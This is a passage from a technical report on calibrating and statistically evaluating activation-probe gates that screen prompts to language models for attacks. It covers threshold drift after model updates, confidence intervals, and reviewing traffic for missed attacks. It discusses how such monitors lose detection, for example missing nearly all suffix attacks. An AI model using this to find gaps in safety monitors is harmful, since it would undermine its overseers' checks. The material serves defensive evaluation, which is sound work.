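which is how much more common such prompts are now than in the stored set. In the example, a security prompt has a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4 and an ordinary one has a weight of 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. The total weight is 1,000, so a 1% target allows prompts with a total weight of 10 above the threshold. Two security prompts weigh 8 and three weigh 12. The threshold therefore moves up until it flags only two of the 50 stored security prompts, for an estimated FPR of 0.8%.

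The full method also counts the weight of the incoming prompt $x$. It uses the lowest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\, s_i > t} w_i}{w(x) + \sum_i w_i} \le \alpha.$$

This adjustment keeps the FPR within the target on average over calibration sets, but it can prevent the gate from flagging some prompts. With a total weight of 1,000 and a 1% target, a prompt whose own weight exceeds about 10.1 uses up the full 1%, so the gate can't flag it at any score. Prompts of a kind that is common now but was rare in the stored set would always pass.

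Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, using prediction intervals that should miss the true value 10% of the time. After they artificially shifted the data, ordinary intervals missed it 17.8% of the time and weighted intervals 9.2%. They knew the exact weights because they had created the shift. A developer would have to estimate them, for instance by training a classifier to tell stored prompts from current traffic and using its odds as the weights.

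Weighting also makes the sample less informative. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the example, the effective sample size is about 679, which suggests that the 1,000 weighted prompts are as informative as 679 unweighted ones. But this figure describes the whole sample, and a gate's threshold depends on only the few highest scores. Ten prompts scored at or above the threshold before the shift, and only two do after weighting.

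A formula in Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, explains the difference. For a low target $\alpha$ and $m$ calibration prompts, the variance of the estimated FPR is approximately

$$\frac{\alpha\,\bar{w}_{\text{tail}}}{m},$$

where $\bar{w}_{\text{tail}}$ is the average weight of new harmless prompts that score above the threshold. The estimate is therefore about as precise as if it rested on $\alpha m/\bar{w}_{\text{tail}}$ flagged prompts, or 10/4 = 2.5 in the example. Its standard deviation is about 0.6 percentage points, twice the value without weights. An effective sample size of 679 would have implied only 0.4. The problem is worst when the kinds of prompts that have become common are also the ones that score highest, as with security questions.

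Larger shifts can make weighting useless. Fomin's classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset from its activations 89% of the time. If new traffic is that easy to tell from the stored prompts, a few stored prompts will get most of the weight. The theorem quoted in *KMM-CP* (2026) also requires the calibration data to cover everything that occurs in use. If a tenth of the harmless traffic is in a language that the stored set lacks, no weighting of the stored prompts can represent that traffic. Even if the FPR on the other nine tenths is 1%, the overall FPR could be anything from 0.9% to 10.9%.

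Unlabeled traffic also contains some attacks, which increase the estimated weights of stored harmless prompts that resemble them. This can raise the threshold during a wave of attacks.

### Estimating a changed prevalence

A change in prevalence alone affects precision but doesn't require a new threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the same kind of weighting to this case, but the developer has to estimate the new prevalence first.

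Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the classifier's known error rates. If a gate flags a share $q$ of all traffic, then $q = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$, so the prevalence is

$$\pi = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, start from calibrated probabilities instead. Their procedure corrects each prompt's probability for a guessed prevalence, uses the average corrected probability as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

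Both methods assume that the scores within each class have not shifted, and even a small shift can cause a large error when attacks are rare. Suppose a gate with a detection rate of 80% and an FPR of 1% flags 1.2% of traffic. The formula gives a prevalence of 0.25%. If the FPR has risen to 1.1%, the true prevalence is 0.13%.

A larger change can be just as ambiguous. If the flagged share rises from 1.2% to 2%, prevalence may have risen from 0.25% to about 1.3%, or the FPR may have risen from 1% to 1.8%. The developer needs more reviewers in the first case and a new threshold in the second, and has to label some of the flagged prompts to find out which occurred.

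### Correcting scores and activations after an update

Shire and Kim also tested repairs that don't need a set of known harmless prompts. Quantile transfer finds the share of traffic that the old threshold flagged and sets the new one to flag the same share. Restandardization keeps the threshold and the probe's weights, but recomputes the mean and standard deviation that the probe uses to rescale each number in the activation. The results depended on which prompts the repair used:

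| Repair | Prompts used | FPR as a multiple of its target |
|---|---|---:|
| Re-set threshold | Stored harmless prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Quantile transfer | Traffic, 1% harmful before and after | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| Quantile transfer | Traffic, 1% harmful before and 5% after | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Restandardization | Probe's training prompts, half harmful | 1.01 to 1.71 |
| Restandardization | Traffic, 1% harmful | 4.7 to 24.4 |

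Quantile transfer fails when attacks become more common because it holds the total number of alarms constant. The additional harmful prompts take up most of the alarms, so the threshold has to rise and the gate misses a larger share of attacks. In the test with 5% harmful traffic, detection fell to between 20.5% and 32%. With 25% harmful traffic, it was below 7%.

Restandardizing on traffic gave a higher FPR than no repair in eight of the nine combinations. This is probably because the probe's scale came from data that was half harmful, where an ordinary harmless prompt lies well below the average. When the average comes from mostly harmless traffic, the same prompt lies close to it and gets a much higher score.

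Realignment runs the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones. The old probe then scores the mapped activations. In Duan's tests, as Shire and Kim summarize them, realignment repaired all 111 probes that had lost enough AUROC to need it. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70.

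Realignment was less successful at restoring the FPR. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on 27 updates, including nine of their own fine-tunes. AUROC stayed within Duan's limits every time, with or without realignment. The FPR missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a general linear map (ridge regression), and in 13 with a map that only rotates or reflects the activations (Procrustes). A developer who realigns activations therefore still has to measure the FPR on harmless prompts and may have to reset the threshold.

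Such repairs also have a theoretical limit. According to Shire and Kim, *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift* (2026), an anonymous submission on probes that predict a vision-language model's errors, shows that no correction computed from unlabeled scores alone can give calibrated probabilities after every possible update.

### Adding a few labeled examples

If the ranking itself has become worse, a developer can train the probe further on labeled prompts from the new setting. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested how many examples this takes. Its probes detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, where a model's answer could have serious consequences. These conversations need not be malicious, so the task differs from detecting attacks.

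McKenzie and colleagues trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples from GPT-4o, using activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. They tested them on six other datasets, including medical records, mental-health posts, tool use and attacks on chatbots. The best probes had a mean AUROC of about 0.91. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a classifier. The researchers conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could serve as the only monitor where false positives directly affect users.

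McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues then trained the probes for 20 more passes on examples from each test dataset's own source, half of them high-stakes. In a LessWrong summary of the study, they report that 32 labeled examples raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than that of any language model they had tested. Probes trained on both the synthetic data and the new examples did better than probes trained on the new examples alone, even with 256 of them.

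The gains may be smaller in deployment. GPT-4o labeled both the training and test data, and the researchers removed ambiguous cases, which makes the test easier. They agreed with 86.7% of the labels they checked by hand. Two of the six datasets had no separate examples for further training, so the experiment covers only four. The probes did poorly on one of the excluded datasets, the mental-health posts, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

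McKenzie and colleagues also measured the improvement in AUROC, so its effect on detection at a low FPR is uncertain. If the scores for each class followed normal curves of equal width, raising AUROC from 0.91 to 0.97 would raise detection at an FPR of 1% from about 33% to 63%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the original probe's detection rate of 43% was higher than such curves would give.

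Collecting 32 examples is hard when attacks are rare, because the developer needs enough of each kind. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a random sample needs about 16,000 prompts to contain 16 attacks. The developer could find attacks faster among the prompts the gate flags, but those would only include attacks it already catches. Examples of one attack can also make a detector worse at catching others, as Tehabsim and colleagues found with MTK.

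Further training also changes the scores, so the developer needs a new threshold and separate harmless prompts to set it. Even the 128 low-stakes examples in the larger set would be too few, because certifying a threshold for a 1% target requires at least 299.

### Sending alarms to a second classifier

A developer can reduce the harm from false alarms by having a second classifier check whatever the probe flags, as in Anthropic's two-stage system. Suppose the probe flags 5% of a million harmless requests, and the second classifier refuses 1% of those it checks, or 500 requests. If a shift raises the probe's false positive rate to 12.6%, the second classifier checks 126,000 harmless requests instead of 50,000, but refuses only 1,260. Without the second classifier, all 126,000 would be refused. The shift therefore mostly adds computation, as long as the second classifier doesn't fail on the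 same prompts.

This arrangement also allows a looser first threshold. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that an FPR of 20% to 40% could be reasonable for a probe whose alarms only trigger further analysis, and their probes detect far more at such rates. They tested a version that sends the prompts with probe scores closest to the median to a language model, then averages the probe's score with the model's. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second classifier, checking 40% of the prompts gave the same AUROC as using that model on all of them.

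That version suits their test data, half of which is high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare, the median prompt is harmless and the most suspicious prompts would never reach the language model. The researchers say they would not recommend this routing rule for deployment.

A second classifier that checks only the inputs the probe flags can't catch attacks the probe misses. If the probe flags 90% of attacks and the second classifier confirms 95% of those, the system stops 85.5%. If a shift lowers the probe's detection rate to 50%, the system stops 47.5%, and even a perfect second classifier could stop only 50%. The developer could lower the probe's threshold and run more checks, but only after discovering that the probe had started to miss more attacks.

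### Whether a good ranking is enough

Since setting a new threshold takes so little compute, a developer might reasonably choose and monitor a probe by its AUROC alone. Shire and Kim's results partly support this. AUROC barely changed in their main tests, and training a new probe on the updated model typically changed it by no more than 0.01. The old probe therefore ranked prompts about as well as a new one, and correcting the FPR required running 1,000 stored prompts through the model once.

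But someone has to notice that the threshold needs correcting, and AUROC can stay stable even when it does. Until someone notices, a service with a million harmless requests a day would block about 140,000 more of them daily if its false positive rate rose from 1% to 15%, as it did after the Mistral update. The developer also needs harmless prompts that resemble current traffic, and these may not exist yet if the users have changed.

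Even if a developer resets the threshold quickly and on good evidence, the gate can still miss too many harmful prompts. The Mistral gate caught only about a third of them after its threshold was reset, although its AUROC was 0.91. The probes that Tehabsim and colleagues tested also lost many detections once the threshold was adjusted to fit real users' prompts. A high AUROC makes it more likely that a useful threshold exists, but the developer has to measure detection at the intended FPR to know whether one does.

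### Why harmless prompts can't reveal missed attacks

The false-negative rate depends only on the scores of harmful prompts, so a set of harmless scores is compatible with any rate from 0% to 100%. In the earlier example with normal curves, the gate catches 75% of attacks at an FPR of 1%. If a new attack technique lowers the mean harmful score from 3 to 1, the gate catches only 9%. The harmless scores are the same in both cases, so a larger harmless sample would not help estimate the false-negative rate.

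A developer could infer the false-negative rate from harmless prompts only by assuming that the scores of harmful prompts shift along with those of harmless ones. This assumption roughly held for most of the updates that Shire and Kim tested, but it fails when attackers change their prompts.

Unlabeled traffic helps little when attacks are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the fall in the detection rate from 75% to 9% reduces the flagged share of traffic from about 1.07% to 1.01%. A slight fall in the FPR would have the same effect.

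The developer therefore needs labeled harmful prompts. Stored attacks only show whether the gate still catches those attacks, so reviewers have to read prompts that the gate passed to find misses on new ones. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the gate misses 20% of them, reviewers would have to read about 5,000 randomly chosen passed prompts, on average, to find one miss.

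## Reporting error rates with confidence intervals and across distributions

A measured error rate is an estimate, and it applies only to prompts like those in the test. A confidence interval covers the uncertainty due to the test's limited size but not the effect of a change in the prompts, so a developer also needs to report results on several distributions. Missed attacks in live traffic are the hardest error to measure, because a random sample of traffic contains almost no attacks.

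### Intervals for rare errors

Suppose a gate flags 5 of 10,000 harmless prompts, a measured false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.05%. The usual 95% confidence interval uses a normal approximation. For $k$ errors among $n$ prompts, with $\hat p = k/n$, it is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The width of this interval depends on the measured rate. If a test happens to contain few errors, the estimate is too low and the interval too narrow. If the test contains no errors, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, even though the gate may still make mistakes.

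The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, where the standard error comes from $p$ itself and not from $\hat p$. With $z = 1.96$, solving for $p$ gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the error rate at which the chance of $k$ or more errors is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which the chance of $k$ or fewer is 2.5%. These limits are the 2.5% quantile of $\text{Beta}(k, n-k+1)$ and the 97.5% quantile of $\text{Beta}(k+1, n-k)$.

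| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 false alarms in 10,000 | 0.006% to 0.094% | 0.021% to 0.117% | 0.016% to 0.117% |
| 1 false alarm in 10,000 | −0.010% to 0.030% | 0.002% to 0.057% | 0.0003% to 0.056% |
| 0 misses in 50 attacks | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |

With five false alarms, the true FPR could be a third of the measured rate or more than twice as high.

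Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the results, also contained it too rarely. The researchers recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider the Clopper–Pearson interval wider than necessary.

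Their title warns against the normal approximation for "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but for rare errors even 10,000 can be too few. If the true FPR is 0.05%, a test on 10,000 harmless prompts produces five false alarms on average. The normal interval then contains the true rate in only 87% of tests, compared with 96% for Wilson and 98% for Clopper–Pearson. When the normal interval fails, it nearly always lies entirely below the true rate, so the developer underestimates the FPR.

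*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the normal approximation for tests with many questions. The approximation is reasonable for a model that answers 65% of 5,000 questions correctly. For a gate, the developer should look at the number of errors, not only the number of prompts.

A gate can make no errors in a test and still have a substantial error rate. If its true false-negative rate (FNR) is $p$, it catches all of 50 independent attacks with probability $(1-p)^{50}$. This probability falls to 5% at $p = 5.8\%$, so 5.8% is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the FNR when the gate misses none of the 50. (The table's 7.1% is higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.) Showing with the same confidence that the FNR is below 1% takes 299 attacks without a miss.

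Uncertainty in the FPR also makes precision uncertain. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a detection rate of 80%, an FPR of 0.05% gives a precision of 62%. With the detection rate still fixed, precision is 41% at the upper Clopper–Pearson limit for the FPR and 83% at the lower limit. For quantities that combine several rates, such as precision, Bowyer and colleagues suggest drawing the rates from a Bayesian model and recalculating the quantity for each draw.

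### Prompts that share a template

These intervals assume independent prompts, but developers often write many test prompts from a few templates. If a gate misses one prompt, it will probably miss others from the same template. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the gate's results on two prompts from the same template. For $n$ prompts in equal groups of $m$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

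If 1,000 prompts come from 50 templates, with 20 prompts per template and a within-template correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The prompts are then about as informative as 149 independent ones, and the confidence interval should be about 2.6 times as wide as one that assumes independence.

A developer can also calculate the uncertainty without estimating $\rho$. With $y_i = 1$ for an error and 0 otherwise, the clustered standard error is approximately

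$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \left(\sum_{i \in c}(y_i - \hat p)\right)^2}.$$

The inner sum runs over the prompts in one template. If their results tend to agree, the deviations add up instead of canceling, so the standard error grows. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three tests of Anthropic models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one, so DROP was about as informative as a test with a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10, so the effect has to be measured for each test set.

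Alternatively, the developer can resample whole templates. In the example above, each bootstrap sample consists of 50 templates drawn with replacement, together with all their prompts. The spread of the error rate over several thousand samples gives the interval.

Neither clustered standard errors nor the bootstrap works well with few templates. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered tests, intervals from the clustered standard error still contained the true rate too rarely. If the gate makes no errors, every bootstrap sample also has none, so the interval has zero width. Suppose 50 attacks come from ten templates and the gate always treats prompts from the same template alike. If it misses none of the attacks, the upper bound on the FNR is 26% instead of 5.8%, because the test contains only ten independent results.

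When a gate scores a model's answers, repeated runs of the same prompt should also count as one cluster. The answer can differ each time, so a developer may run a prompt several times to reduce the randomness. In an example where the prompts' difficulty is spread evenly, Miller calculates that running each prompt twice reduces the variance by a third, but that no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds without adding prompts.

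### Comparing two gates on the same prompts

A developer choosing between two gates should test them on the same prompts and compare their results prompt by prompt. Suppose an old gate flags 100 of 10,000 harmless prompts and a new one flags 125. Treated as separate samples, these counts give a 95% interval for the change in the FPR of −0.04 to +0.54 percentage points, so the two gates might have the same FPR.

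Suppose that both gates flag the same 90 prompts, the old gate alone flags another 10, and the new gate alone flags another 35. The prompts on which the gates agree don't contribute to the difference in FPR. The interval for that difference, based on the other 45 prompts, is +0.12 to +0.38 points, so the new gate almost certainly has a higher FPR on prompts like these.

Gao uses both pairing and clustering to test whether adding activations improves on a monitor that reads only the text. On Models Under Pressure, adding activations raised detection from 37.8% to 64.2% at the 5% FPR target. Gao resampled whole medical specialties rather than single prompts, which gave a confidence interval of 15 to 43 percentage points for the gain. At the 10% target, detection rose from 66.6% to 74.2%, but the interval ran from −2 to +22 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

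### Thresholds, seeds and labels

Once a developer has fixed a gate's threshold, the uncertainty about its FPR on similar prompts comes only from the test sample. If the developer also wants to know how well the same procedure would work next time, for instance after a model update, the interval has to account for randomness in the calibration sample and in the probe's training. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which concerns language models as graders, recommends stating which sources of randomness an interval accounts for.

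The choice of calibration sample can matter more than the choice of test sample. In the earlier example, harmless scores follow a normal curve with mean 0 and harmful scores follow one with mean 3. The developer sets the threshold at the tenth largest of 1,000 harmless scores, for a target FPR of 1%. By the Beta law, the true FPR will probably be between 0.5% and 1.7%, which corresponds to detection rates of 66% to 81%. A test on 200 attacks adds an error of about six percentage points in either direction. Together, the two sources of error give a range of roughly 65% to 84%, compared with 69% to 81% from the test sample alone.

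Training can add variation because many probes start from random weights. Kramár and colleagues found that picking the best of 100 training runs on validation data lowered the weighted test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with a typical run, although the median improvement was only 0.3. The choice of probe design had a much larger effect. Developers should report how many runs they trained and how they chose among them, and they should not use the final test data to make that choice.

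Label errors affect low rates the most. Suppose 0.2% of the prompts in a "harmless" test set are really attacks, and the gate flags 80% of them. This adds about 0.16 percentage points to the measured FPR, so a true FPR of 0.1% would appear to be 0.26%. Because the gate flags few prompts in this set, reviewers can check every flagged prompt by hand. But if they check only these apparent errors, every correction makes the gate look better, so they should also check a random sample of the apparent successes.

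Claims about error rates also have to match what the labels measure. When Tehabsim and colleagues reviewed 40 answers that an automated grader had counted as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. They therefore describe their detection rates as the share of attack prompts caught rather than of harmful answers prevented.

A combined bootstrap includes all these sources in one interval. Each of several thousand repetitions has four steps:

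1. Pick one of the trained probes at random, or repeat the whole selection if the developer normally keeps the best.
2. Resample the harmless calibration prompts in whole clusters and set the threshold by the usual rule.
3. Resample the harmless and harmful test prompts, also in whole clusters, and change some labels at random according to the error rates that reviewers found.
4. Calculate the FPR and the detection rate for each attack family.

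Each interval spans the middle 95% of the bootstrap results. If the label errors also bias the rates, the developer has to correct that bias first, since random relabeling only adds more errors. The bootstrap is unreliable when the threshold is among the highest few calibration scores, because resampling cannot produce a score higher than those observed. In that case the developer should report the exact Beta range for the FPR.

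Redrawing the threshold matters most when an attack's prompts have similar scores, as with the suffix attack SAA. MTK detected 11.4% of SAA prompts on Llama-2 (Wilson interval 8.9% to 14.5%), but a slightly lower threshold caught all of them. A combined bootstrap would show this sensitivity, which the Wilson interval misses because it treats the threshold as fixed.

### Summarizing several distributions

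None of these intervals covers a distribution missing from the test. The developer can test several distributions and report the average error, the full table, the worst result, or the spread between them:

| Summary | What it is useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Ranking gates by a single number | A good average can hide a complete failure |
| Full table | Finding the row closest to one's own traffic | It gives no single answer for new traffic |
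| Worst result | Planning for a difficult distribution | It can be extreme by chance if the samples are small |
| Leave-one-dataset-out spread | Estimating how much a new dataset could differ | It depends on which datasets the developer collected |

Kramár and colleagues report both a table and a weighted average. Their selected probe had an average error of 2.64%, compared with 3.53% for an ordinary attention probe. The averages differ by less than one percentage point, which hides the fact that the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, but only 2.4% of older, published jailbreaks.

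The worst result is informative if each test set is large enough. Suppose a gate truly catches 80% of attacks in each of twelve families, and the developer tests 20 prompts from each. The lowest of the twelve measured rates will typically be about 65% by chance. In Tehabsim and colleagues' data, one family has 19 prompts and others have 500, so each detection rate needs a count or an interval beside it.

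The spread in accuracy between datasets can be far larger than the uncertainty in the average. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports leave-one-dataset-out tests on 29 datasets, where the standard deviation of accuracy across datasets was 0.25 to 0.30, compared with 0.01 in ordinary cross-validation. With a standard deviation of 0.27, the standard error of the average is only 0.05. The standard deviation is the relevant figure for predicting accuracy on a new dataset, because the standard error only measures uncertainty in the average.

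A mixed model can separate these two kinds of variation. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommend such models for evaluating AI systems. The model could give each dataset its own log-odds of a false alarm, drawn from a normal distribution. If the mean log-odds correspond to an FPR of 1% and the standard deviation is 1, the FPR on a new dataset will be between 0.14% and 6.7% in 95% of cases. This range assumes that the log-odds are normally distributed and that the new dataset is like the others.

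The worst result offers a guarantee that needs no normal distribution. Suppose a developer measures the FPR on $k$ distributions, and the next distribution is exchangeable with them. Each of the $k+1$ results is then equally likely to be the highest, apart from ties, so

$$P(\text{next FPR} > \text{worst FPR so far}) \le \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

If a gate has been tested on four distributions, there is up to a 20% chance that it will do worse on the next one than on any of the four. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 distributions. If the distributions are independent draws from one population, testing 29 of them gives 95% confidence that the gate would do worse than its worst test result on at most a tenth of that population. Few developers have that many suitable datasets, and adding prompts to the datasets they have doesn't make up for the shortage.

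Exchangeability fails if something makes the next distribution systematically different. An attacker looks for prompts on which the gate fails, so the gate will tend to perform worse on the next attack family than on a random one. A trend, such as users' conversations getting longer, has a similar effect. The developer can also break exchangeability by using the test datasets to choose the probe or threshold, because the gate is then likely to perform better on those datasets than on the next one.

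Datasets that contain similar requests should not count as independent distributions. The rule is therefore most useful for harmless traffic, such as requests from a new customer whose employees resemble those of earlier customers. For new attacks, it gives at best a rough starting point.

### Whether intervals give false assurance

A narrow confidence interval can make an error rate look more reliable than it is. If a gate flags 100 of 10,000 harmless prompts, the Wilson interval for its false positive rate is about 0.8% to 1.2%. After a model update like the one from base to chat Mistral-7B, the true rate could be 15%. Testing a million prompts before the update would have narrowed the interval without making it a better forecast of the rate afterward.

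A confidence interval should not be published alone, but omitting it would make shifts harder to recognize. If a later test gives a different error rate, a developer needs to know the uncertainty in both tests to decide whether the prompts changed or the difference was chance. The interval is best read as the minimum uncertainty for the distribution and model version named beside it. Results on other distributions show how much larger the error could be. If there are no such results, the report should say that nobody has tested the gate outside its calibration traffic.

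### Measuring missed attacks in live traffic

Reviewers have to read live traffic to estimate how many new attacks a gate misses. If 0.01% of inputs are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains one harmful input on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Reviewers would need to read about 500,000 inputs to find 50 harmful ones.

Reviewers can find more misses by reading a larger share of the inputs with high scores. The developer divides the traffic into strata by score, samples each at a different rate, and corrects for those rates afterwards. If reviewers read one in 20 inputs from a stratum, each harmful input they find there counts as 20. With $N_h$ inputs in stratum $h$, $n_h$ of them reviewed and $k_h$ harmful ones found, the estimated number of harmful inputs is

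$$\sum_h \frac{N_h}{n_h}\,k_h.$$

Suppose a gate receives a million inputs in a month. Reviewers read everything it flags and 7,500 of the inputs it passes:

| Score | Inputs | Reviewed | Harmful inputs found | Weight | Estimated harmful inputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Above the threshold | 1,080 | 1,080 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Just below it | 5,000 | 2,500 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Middle | 50,000 | 2,500 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
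| Low | 943,920 | 2,500 | 0 | 378 | 0 |

The gate caught 80 harmful inputs and missed an estimated 32, for an FNR of 29%. If there were 32 misses, a random sample of 7,500 passed inputs would most likely have contained none of them. The reviewers found seven misses by sampling according to score.

The estimate still depends heavily on the single harmful input in the middle stratum, which accounts for 20 of the 32 estimated misses. Without it, the estimated FNR would be 13%, and with a second one it would be 39%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a language model to find pregnancies in police crash reports, has the same problem. Its reviewers found one missed case, with a weight of 4.9. The 27 reports that the model had correctly left unflagged had an average weight of about 55. If the missed case had been weighted that heavily, the estimated number of misses would have been about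 eleven times as high.

The low stratum is a more serious problem. The review found no harmful inputs among 2,500, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.12%, or about 1,130 misses in a stratum of 943,920 inputs. The FNR could then be as high as 94%. The review is therefore good evidence that the gate misses some attacks, but it cannot establish that the FNR is low.

Stratified sampling works better when the classifier gives nearly all positive cases high scores. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested it on a classifier that finds paragraphs about topics such as wages, sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands. Compared with random sampling, this reduced the standard deviation of the estimated detection rate from 0.034 to 0.014. In that data, most paragraphs about wages scored above 0.9, and paragraphs scoring below 0.6 were very rarely about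 wages. A developer can't assume that a gate will give nearly all positive cases high scores, because successful attacks often get very low ones.

Reviewers therefore need to check some cases in the low stratum, even if they rarely find anything there. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends combining fixed strata, which protect against misleading scores, with extra sampling of the most suspicious cases inside each stratum. A developer could also rank the low stratum by a different detector, such as a text classifier, which may find attacks that the probe passed with high confidence. Reviewers would still find an attack only by chance if both detectors missed it.

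Using a language model as the reviewer makes larger samples affordable, but its own errors can outnumber the attacks. Suppose the model correctly labels a share $q_1$ of harmful inputs and a share $q_0$ of harmless ones. If it labels a share $\hat p$ of all inputs harmful, the true share is

$$\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates $q_0$ and $q_1$ for models that grade answers, using a set that people have also labeled. Suppose a model labels 1.5% of passed inputs harmful, and it correctly labels 90% of harmful inputs ($q_1$) and 99% of harmless ones ($q_0$). The true harmful share is then about 0.56%, but if $q_0$ is really 98.5%, the true share is zero. At a prevalence of 0.01%, even a model with $q_0 = 99.9\%$ would wrongly label about ten harmless inputs for every attack. Such a model can help choose which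 inputs people should read, but the number of inputs it labels harmful is of little use as an estimate of the FNR.

### A worked report

Suppose a developer describes a gate with the words "1% FPR, 95% detection". A reader can't tell whether the 1% is a target or a measurement, what one alarm counts against, or which attacks the 95% refers to. A fuller description of the same invented gate might look like this:

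| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gate and action | Linear probe on one middle layer; an alarm sends the conversation to a second classifier |
| Model | Version 4.2, chat template 7 |
| Alarm unit | One conversation; an alarm at any message counts |
| Target FPR | At most 1%, with 95% confidence |
| Calibration data | 10,000 harmless conversations from 10,000 users, 1–14 September 2026 |
| Threshold | 84th largest calibration score |
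| Probe selection | Best of 20 training runs on separate validation data |
| Live misses | Reviewers read 6,000 passed conversations in September and found 4 attacks; no useful upper limit on the FNR |
| Recalibration trigger | Any change to the model or template, or 75 or more, or 15 or fewer, false alarms among 5,000 new harmless conversations |

The results for each kind of input come next, with 95% Wilson intervals:

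| Input | Flagged | Rate | Interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless: ordinary traffic, 15–30 September | 47 of 5,000 | 0.94% | 0.71% to 1.25% |
| Harmless: not in English | 31 of 2,000 | 1.6% | 1.1% to 2.2% |
| Harmless: more than 50 messages | 14 of 400 | 3.5% | 2.1% to 5.8% |
| Harmless: security engineers | 62 of 1,000 | 6.2% | 4.9% to 7.9% |
| Attacks: direct requests | 285 of 300 | 95% | 92% to 97% |
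| Attacks: role-play, 20 templates | 164 of 200 | 82% | 70% to 90% |
| Attacks: hidden in documents | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Attacks: added suffix | 9 of 100 | 9% | 5% to 16% |

The short description was true, since the target FPR was 1% and the gate caught 95% of direct requests. But the gate flags security engineers at about six times the target rate and misses nearly all suffix attacks. A company whose customers are security engineers would probably reject this gate or calibrate it separately, while the operator of a general chatbot might accept it alongside another detector for suffix attacks.

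The role-play interval is wider than it would be for 200 independent prompts because it was calculated assuming a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same template, which reduces the effective sample size to 54. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate. If the eight results are independent, the chance that at least one interval misses is 34%. For 95% confidence in all eight at once, the developer could use 99.4% intervals.

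Fewer than 15 or more than 75 false alarms among 5,000 new conversations triggers recalibration. A threshold set at the 84th largest of 10,000 scores should produce about 42 false alarms among 5,000 similar conversations. If nothing has changed, the chance of a count outside these limits is below one in 1,000, even allowing for uncertainty in the threshold. The lower limit matters because a gate that suddenly flags very little may have started to miss more attacks. A change to the model or template triggers recalibration immediately.

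Developers should settle most of these entries before they see the test results. Gao proposes fixing eight of them in advance: what the monitor predicts, what information other monitors may use, what counts as the same case, when the monitor reads the activations, the alarm unit, the monitor used for comparison, the calibration procedure and the costs. Otherwise a developer could, for example, switch the alarm unit from conversations to messages after seeing that the FPR per message is lower. Shire and Kim go further and publish all 137 entries in their register of analyses, including the predictions that failed.

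The developer should publish the score, label, dataset and template for each test prompt, or share them with an auditor if the prompts are sensitive. Software such as *evalci* (2026) computes intervals and comparisons from a table of individual results. With the individual scores, a reader can also calculate error rates at another threshold, or reweight the results for harmless prompts to match the mix in their own traffic.
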